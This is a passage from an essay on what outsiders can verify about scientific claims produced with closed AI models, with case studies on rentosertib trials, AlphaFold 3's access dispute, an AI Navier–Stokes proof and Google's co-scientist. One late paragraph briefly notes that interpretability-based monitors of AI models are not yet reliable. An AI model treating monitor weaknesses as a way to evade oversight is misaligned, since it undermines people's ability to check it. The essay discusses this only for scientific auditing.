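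The first trial in patients left a lot of uncertainty. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report on a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial's main purpose was to test safety:

| Treatment | Patients | Patients with at least one adverse event |
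|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 |
| placebo | 17 | 12 |

Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml).

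The difference between the groups is about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a margin of roughly 130 ml either way, so the trial doesn't rule out that this dose had no effect on lung capacity. The highlighted result is also the best of three doses, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate the effect. Single measurements can matter a lot in groups this small. Insilico Medicine mentions a placebo patient whose lung capacity differed by more than 600 ml between two measurements before treatment began, and an error of 600 ml in one patient would shift the average of a group of 17 by 35 ml. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

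Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company will enrol 320 patients in Phase 3 at about 50 sites and treat each for 52 weeks. It expects to finish enrolment by November 2028 and have initial results by December 2029, with approval possible by September 2030. If half the patients take a placebo and measurements vary as much as in Phase 2a, the margin of error will shrink from 130 ml to a little over 40 ml. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI greatly speeds up the work before human trials, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". He dates the choice of TNIK to the end of 2019, so the first results from the main test of that choice are expected ten years after it was made.

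Nobody needs access to PandaOmics or Chemistry42 to run the trial or interpret its results. Outsiders have to wait for them because lungs scar slowly and the company has to recruit enough patients with a rare disease.

### Whether it works for the proposed reason

If the Phase 3 trial succeeds, it will show that rentosertib slows the disease, but not that it does so by blocking TNIK. When Ren and colleagues tested the drug against a large panel of kinases, it inhibited TNIK most strongly, but at somewhat higher concentrations it also inhibited several others involved in scarring. One of these, TGFBR1, is part of the receptor for TGF-β, a signal that drives much of the scarring. The drug could work partly or entirely through these other kinases.

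Some of the evidence for TNIK is fairly good. When Ren and colleagues reduced TNIK in lung cancer cells without using the drug, gene activity changed in similar ways to when they added the drug. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different TNIK inhibitor reduced scarring in the lungs of irradiated mice. Both results would be misleading about the drug only if several coincidences happened together.

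The evidence from patients' blood is weaker. Insilico Medicine says that changes in blood proteins "further validated the biological mechanism", because proteins linked to scarring fell in the high-dose group and the changes correlated with better lung function. But those proteins might fall whenever scarring slows, whatever the cause. A better test would alter TNIK in mice so that the drug can't attach to it. If the drug still protected their lungs, it would have to be acting on something else.

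A larger trial wouldn't show how much of the drug's effect goes through TNIK, because researchers would need to know how each patient would fare on the drug if TNIK stayed as active as it is without the drug. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, put such quantities in the same class as the share of patients a drug helps, which randomisation alone can't identify.

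A patient with scarred lungs has little reason to care which kinase rentosertib works through, but the company does, because Zhavoronkov suggests that TNIK may be involved in more than 60 other conditions. If the drug works through TGFBR1, a successful lung trial provides much less evidence about those conditions.

### Past events and distant effects

Nobody can run an experiment to test some causal claims, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's recovery. Suppose a patient recovered after taking the drug from the earlier example, where 50% of patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. Of every 50 patients who recover with the drug, between 20 and 50 would not have recovered without it. The probability that the drug caused this patient's recovery is therefore between 40% and 100%, assuming that nothing else sets the patient apart.

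Courts face the same question when someone blames an illness on a chemical. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the chemical to more than double the risk. If it does, and nothing confounds the comparison, the chemical is more likely than not to have caused a given case. The rule is conservative, because the chemical may still be the probable cause when the increase is smaller. In the drug example, the rate rises by only two-thirds, but the probability that the drug was the cause could be as high as 100%.

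These calculations rely on rates from many similar cases. A claim that drought caused a particular ancient kingdom to collapse has few comparable cases, and historians may disagree about which to count. If a closed model makes such a claim, outsiders can check its dates, its sources, and whether the drought came before the collapse. The order of events could refute the claim but not establish it.

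Long-run effects pose a more practical problem. Wu and Wang class them with average effects, so a trial could identify them if it lasted long enough. Testing a claim that some childhood diet prevents dementia in old age would take about 70 years. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial compares patients for 52 weeks, and according to Proffitt they can then choose to continue on the drug. From then on, who takes the drug is no longer random, so any later difference in survival could reflect who chose to stay on it. Researchers often rely on a short-term measure such as lung capacity instead, but they must then assume that patients whose lungs hold more air after a year will also live longer.

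### Partial checks

When a trial isn't possible, checkers can still test some of the assumptions behind a causal claim. Suppose the model in the pear study found a real link between eating pears and having fewer headaches, not one produced by hidden attempts. The model's explanation is that pears improve sleep and better sleep prevents headaches. A causal diagram of this explanation has an arrow from pears to sleep and another from sleep to headaches.

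If, as in the diagram, pears affect headaches only through sleep and nothing else connects them, then among people who sleep equally well, those who eat pears should have as many headaches as those who don't. The diagram is wrong if the survey shows otherwise, but a match doesn't prove it right, because other diagrams have the same implication. For example, people who sleep well may have more energy to shop for fruit, so that sleep affects both pears and headaches. In that case, eating pears won't prevent any headaches. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) describes this ambiguity as the fundamental limitation of choosing between diagrams by such tests. With only two variables, as in the X and Y example, the tests can't distinguish the two directions.

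Another check uses a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause couldn't affect. Pears don't prevent sunburn, so if pear eaters also have fewer sunburns, they are probably more careful about their health in general, and this may explain the headaches too. If they have just as many sunburns, general carefulness becomes a less likely explanation. A negative control is useful only if the suspected confounder would affect it, so this one wouldn't reveal a difference in sleep, which has little to do with sunburn.

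Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose 10% of pear eaters have frequent headaches, compared with 20% of other people, and pears have no effect on headaches. Sleep could produce this difference if 5% of good sleepers and 25% of bad sleepers had frequent headaches, and if 75% of pear eaters but only 25% of other people slept well. A reader can then look up how common good sleep is in each group and judge whether such large differences are plausible. But if bad sleep raised the risk of headaches by only 50%, it couldn't explain a twofold difference, even if every pear eater slept well and nobody else did.

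An analyst can also report the range of answers that remains possible under weaker and stronger assumptions. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* does this for a trial of colorectal cancer screening, in which assigning people to screening lowered their risk by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. Without further assumptions, the data gave very little information about what would have happened if everyone assigned to screening had been screened. Under fairly reasonable assumptions, the fall in risk would have been at most 0.6 points. Someone deciding whether to pay for screening could use that limit, and anyone who doubts an assumption can see how much the range depends on it.

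Checkers can partly test the claim that a drug harms nobody. In the example with recovery rates of 50% and 30%, the claim would mean that the drug helps exactly 20% of patients. Tian and Pearl show that it would also mean that when people choose for themselves whether to take the drug, between 30% and 50% of them should recover, whichever of them take it. If a survey of such people finds that 60% recovered, the drug may harm some patients who wisely avoid it, or the people in the survey may have been healthier than those in the trial. Mueller and Pearl's example has this ambiguity, since 70% of the men in the survey survived, compared with 49% of the men who received the drug in the trial. They conclude that the drug kills some men, while a sceptic would suspect that the two groups of men were different.

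### When a prediction fails

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some of them looked for another planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

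If rentosertib fails in Phase 3, Insilico could conclude that blocking TNIK was the wrong idea, or it could say that the dose was too low, 52 weeks was too short, or the patients were already too ill. As with a failed synthesis, how much the failure should count against TNIK depends on how likely these other explanations were beforehand. If a reader had thought there was a 50% chance that blocking TNIK works, and the trial was 90% likely to detect a real benefit, a failure would reduce that chance to about 9%.

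Researchers can make a failure more informative by testing the other assumptions separately. For example, they could measure how much of the drug reaches the lungs and whether TNIK becomes less active there. If TNIK does become less active and patients still don't improve, the company can no longer blame the dose. It also helps to preregister which results would count against the claim, since supporters can save almost any hypothesis if they can choose afterwards what to blame.

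### Whether opening the model would help

PandaOmics gives some idea of what outsiders could learn from looking inside a model that makes a causal claim. Ren and colleagues analysed why the program scored TNIK so highly, and found that one reason was that TNIK is closely connected to genes already associated with the disease. This explains the ranking and would help a biologist decide whether to take it seriously. But it isn't evidence of what happens to patients when a drug blocks TNIK. The company needs 320 patients to find that out.

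In the X and Y example, the records fit both accounts equally well, so checkers can't tell which variable is the cause by inspecting the weights of a model trained only on those records. With access to the model, checkers might find that it answered for a bad reason, such as naming whichever variable comes first in the file. That would be a reason to ignore the answer, but X might still be the cause. They might instead find that the model had learned from a report of an experiment in which someone set X by hand. The experiment would then be the evidence, and checkers would need its data rather than the weights.

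## What access to the model would add

If a theorem has a Lean proof that outsiders can check, it hardly matters that the model behind it is closed. Duede gives a more general explanation, although it concerns opacity rather than secrecy. A network is opaque when people can't work out how it gets from its input to its answer, which is normally true even for the people who built it and can read every weight. Duede argues that opacity does no harm if scientists take only suggestions from the network and then justify the resulting claim in some other way. Likewise, if a claim doesn't rest on a closed model's reasoning, readers lose no evidence when the company keeps that reasoning secret.

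One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the measurements mattered most to the predictions. The researchers combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They then constructed knots that broke the formula, corrected it, and proved that for every knot of a broad type called hyperbolic,

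|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³,

where c is a fixed number, and the volume and r are two more geometric measurements. The proof doesn't mention the network, and it would be just as valid if the network had been wrong about every knot.

Duede's other example is a network that learned to predict where aftershocks would follow a main earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the network gave the first a higher score 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities were relevant. The improved theory has to be justified by physical principles and by its own predictions, which anyone can compare with later earthquakes.

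In both cases, though, the researchers could run the network themselves. The knot researchers found the three important measurements by calculating how the predictions responded to each input. Duede points out that they could have tried combinations of inputs instead, but that also requires being able to run a network. If a company had kept the network closed and published only its accuracy, a proof of the theorem would have been just as certain, but outsiders would have found the theorem harder to discover.

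### AlphaFold 3

Duede's defence doesn't cover outputs that scientists treat as findings in their own right. Duede's example is protein structure prediction, which became the subject of the best-known dispute about access. On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website.

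Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that outsiders could not test the AlphaFold3 paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how such molecules bind was one of the paper's central claims. *Nature* had accepted pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that a computer can't run. Wankowicz and colleagues estimate that turning it into a working program would take months, and nobody could then fully confirm that the copy matched the original.

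The AlphaFold 3 paper is the best case for access, because its main claim was about the model. A laboratory could have measured any single structure that AlphaFold 3 predicted, but outsiders need predictions for many cases they chose themselves to check an accuracy rate. The public benchmark Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 measured structures of small molecules bound to proteins. At ten predictions a day, one user would need 260 days to predict them all, even if the website had accepted all the molecules.

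*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for reasons that can include biosecurity, and then works with the researchers on alternatives such as pseudocode. Biosecurity is a serious reason to restrict some biological models. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) describes the worry that people could misuse these models to cause harm, but says the largest barrier is the difficulty of turning a digital design into a working protein.

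Safety risk was a weak reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* recounts that Google DeepMind had defended the website as a balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests. *Nature* made a better argument in an editorial, which said that journals should work with private companies so that their research goes through peer review, but this argument is much weaker if a reviewer can't get the code.

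More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May. Google DeepMind had already promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights. Approval took two or three days, according to Goddard (2024) in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*.

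### What outsiders learned once they could run it

Competitors could now test AlphaFold 3 themselves. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a rival model, reports a success rate of 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 on the Runs N' Poses benchmark and 85.2% for the rival. A success is a physically valid prediction within 2 Å of the measured position.

These figures also depend on how many predictions a model is allowed per case. *Pearl*'s standard measure counts a case as a success if the best of five predictions is close enough. If each prediction had an independent 40% chance of being right, the success rate by this measure would be 92%. A chemist who doesn't know the true structure can't tell which of the five to use, so the chemist needs the success rate of the single prediction the model ranks first. With access to the model, outsiders can calculate whichever figure they need.

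People with access to the model can also see how much repeated predictions vary. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses 13,396 sets of 25 predictions by several models, along with data on how closely each case resembled the models' training data. As its title indicates, predictions that agree with one another are more likely to be accurate. A reader who has only one published structure can't apply this test. However, the study used predictions that others had already released, so one group with access can give everyone else the evidence they need by releasing its repeated predictions.

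In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, and kept it private. Its 27-page technical report impressed scientists in the field but gave little idea of how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American. Clinical Laboratory International reported that developers of open-source models criticised the lack of detail about the system's design and training.

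Isomorphic Labs did meet one of the earlier demands by presenting IsoDDE without a journal's endorsement, which gave readers less reason to think that independent reviewers had checked it. Wankowicz and colleagues had written that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would have been appropriate for an announcement on a company website, and ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* had suggested a blog post or a preprint (a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed).

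Outsiders still couldn't test Isomorphic Labs' main claim about IsoDDE, that it can predict "truly novel systems". What counts as novel depends on what the system trained on, and a protein that looks new to a reader may closely resemble one in the training data. Outsiders could test the claim without the weights if several laboratories gave the company sequences of proteins whose structures they had measured but not yet published, and scored every prediction. The CASP contest already works this way.

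### When reliability is the evidence

Some outputs come with no independent justification, so readers have to judge them by their source. Duede accepts that a network's past accuracy gives some support to its next answer, but thinks this usually falls short of what scientists in most fields require. Durán and Formanek (2018) are more generous in *Grounds for trust*, arguing that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even though it has far too many steps for a person to follow.

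Their argument builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Producing one true belief isn't enough. In Goldman's example, a bad espresso machine can make a good cup by luck, but the next cup is likely to be good only if the machine is reliable.

On the original theory, people can be justified by a reliable process without knowing that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they list four sources for these:

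- verification and validation, which check that the program carries out its mathematics correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether substantially different models give the same result;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weaker because experts have their own peculiarities.

A closed model prevents only some of these checks. Outsiders can't verify the program without its code, but they can compare its outputs with measurements and look for the same result with other models. But AI models that learned from the same texts may share mistakes. A model's track record is useful only if it includes the failures. Each check needs its own reasons for trust, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, but human observers and laboratory instruments raise the same difficulty.

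If they are right, evidence about the model is part of the evidence for its claims. It adds more when the other checks are weaker. The earlier example of a check with a 1% error rate showed that results that pass an imperfect check are much more trustworthy if many of the candidates were already right, so it helps to know how often the model is right. Knowing this adds almost nothing for a theorem that several Lean kernels have accepted, but it may be nearly all the evidence there is for a predicted structure that nobody has measured.

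Durán and Formanek's view fits weather forecasts better than Duede's, because after thousands of scored forecasts, people can reasonably act on the next one without knowing how the model works. Duede's caution makes more sense for unusual claims. A model with an excellent record in short physics calculations has no record in explaining why an ancient kingdom collapsed, and it isn't clear which of its past answers are similar enough to be evidence that its explanation is right.

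### Why chosen successes give no error rate

A developer can't establish such a record by publishing its best results. If it publishes only results that pass a sound check, those results will all be correct no matter how often the model fails, as with the imaginary laboratory's 90 theorems.

Suppose instead that outsiders choose twenty problems in advance and the model solves 18. The probability of solving exactly 18 is about 29% if the model's true success rate is 90%, and about 0.02% if it is 50%. The result is therefore more than 1,500 times as likely at a 90% success rate as at 50%. With only twenty problems, though, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

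OpenAI disclosed more than most developers do about the search that led to its Navier–Stokes proof. Its agents worked on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other important ones, and about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) they wrote went into Navier–Stokes. Readers still can't calculate a success rate by counting the other Millennium problems as failures, because OpenAI moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The agents might have solved some of those problems with more time.

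### Whose ideas were in the Navier–Stokes proof

Checking that proof cannot show whether it drew on the unpublished work of Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The pair had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI says it began training its new model on 28 August, heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had fallen, and had its own proof on 5 September.

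Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff about this, they said the model did not look up user data. He also asked whether it had trained on the sessions and, by his account, got no answer. He has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and is "not accusing anyone of anything", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

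OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out an influence through de-identified data. A day later, the company told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. This much stronger denial covers the weeks when the pair made most of their progress, but it does not cover Alpöge's prompts or older prompts, and outsiders have no way to confirm it.

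Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether one influenced the other, either. Both groups relied heavily on a public method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which adds infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. In their version, the force that pushes the fluid became too irregular for the prize problem. Both AI-assisted groups seem to have found ways to keep it smooth. The proofs could therefore resemble each other because both build on the same method. An unusual mistake in both would be better evidence of copying, but its absence wouldn't rule out influence.

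OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The prompts would reveal any hints from OpenAI's staff, but not what the model had learned in training. An auditor would need a list of the training data to check that, and some assurance that the list was complete.

With access to the model, an auditor could also test whether it had trained on the private drafts. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and text it has trained on tends to get unusually high probabilities. The auditor could compare the drafts' probabilities with those of paraphrases that no model had trained on. If the drafts scored much higher, that would suggest that the model had trained on them. If they didn't, the model might still have learned an idea without the wording. The test would also need the right version of the model, because OpenAI was still training it during the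 search and switched its agents to a newer version partway through. Later training text may include the pair's published papers.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours inspired its effort, so that influence isn't in dispute. Just hearing that someone has solved a problem is useful because it makes an expensive search seem more likely to succeed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

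### Whether the co-scientist made a discovery

A similar question arose in February 2025 about Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but need to take tails from viruses to get into a new cell. His team had found that they can use tails from different viruses and so enter different species, but had not yet published this. Penadés gave the problem to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was the same explanation. Surprised, he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

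The team's experiments had already shown that the hypothesis was correct, but it was less clear how much of it the system had worked out itself. *New Scientist* reported the following month that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which describes how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the tails could come only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later found that tails floating outside the cell also work. The co-scientist may have reached the right answer partly by overlooking a restriction that had misled the researchers. Penadés said that the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

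Connecting published results is still useful, because scientists often make progress that way, but it is a smaller achievement than finding the mechanism without the earlier paper. The list of documents the system received was enough to correct the impression that it had worked without that paper. With query access, outsiders could also run the system with and without the paper to see whether it needed the paper to find the answer. They couldn't remove anything the underlying model had learned in training, so the test would be fair only if the paper was also missing from the training data.

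### What each kind of access reveals

Logs record the prompts, the documents the system read and the attempts that failed. Luo and colleagues' experiment with an AI auditor showed that logs are the best remedy for hidden attempts. But they can be very long. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and someone reading one every ten seconds would need 7,500 hours. An auditor would have to search the logs with software, and would still have to trust that the developer had left nothing out.

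Querying the model lets outsiders see how it behaves on cases the developer didn't choose. They can measure its accuracy, and they can repeat a question or alter one detail to see whether the answer changes. AlphaMissense's full table of scores gives readers much of this without a live model. The theory of outcome indistinguishability shows that queries can sometimes expose errors that a sample of predictions can't. But the developer sees every question, so a drug company may not want to submit its unpublished molecules. The developer can also limit the number of questions, as the AlphaFold 3 website did, or change the model from one week to the next.

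In supervised testing, outsiders write the questions and watch the developer run the model. The developer doesn't have to open the model to everyone, and the observers can make sure that nobody helps it or discards its bad answers. The observers have to fix the number of questions and the scoring in advance and keep the questions secret until the test begins. Everyone else then relies on their report, as mathematicians did at first with the Yang–Mills review. The results apply only to the version and set-up tested. A model that answers alone in ten minutes may perform very differently from 10,000 copies working together for four days.

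With the weights, outsiders can do most of this privately and as often as they like, if they have enough computers. They can also keep an exact copy, so that a later update doesn't spoil the comparison. But weights don't come with the training data, the prompts or a count of attempts, and answering some questions requires training a model again. GEN reports that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University used OpenFold, its trainable version of AlphaFold 2, to show that the system could predict the rough shape of protein sheets after training only on helices. The researchers needed training code and data for this, as well as a finished model.

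The weights specify every calculation a network makes, but Duede notes that people mostly can't interpret those calculations in terms of the subject the network is about. Anthropic has full access to its own models, yet in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. They might show an auditor that a model's internal activity concerned a particular paper, which would be a good reason to look for that paper in the training data, but they couldn't yet confirm that an answer was right.

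The table compares what the three kinds of material or access could supply for different claims. Supervised testing is a limited form of query access.

| Claim | What the output settles | What is missing | Process record | Query access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem, with a Lean proof | the formal statement is proved | a reader's judgement that it matches the announced theorem | no | no | no |
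| A predicted structure or material | whether it is physically plausible | a measurement | no | no | no |
| A finding from one dataset | whether the analysis fits the data, if they are public | the number of analyses tried | yes, if complete | no | no |
| A set of forecasts | how accurate they were, once the outcomes are known | forecasts for cases left out | only if it includes them | yes | yes |
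| A causal claim | whether it fits the observations | an experiment, or support for the assumptions | only if it includes an experiment | no | no |
| The origin of an idea | how closely it resembles earlier work | the documents and training data used | yes, if it covers training | partly, through memory tests | partly, through memory tests |
| The model's general success rate | nothing beyond the published cases | results on cases the developer didn't choose | only if it covers every attempt | yes, for the cases tested | yes, for the cases tested |
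| The reason for an answer | what the model wrote about its reasons | the calculation that produced the answer | partly | partly | partly, with present methods |
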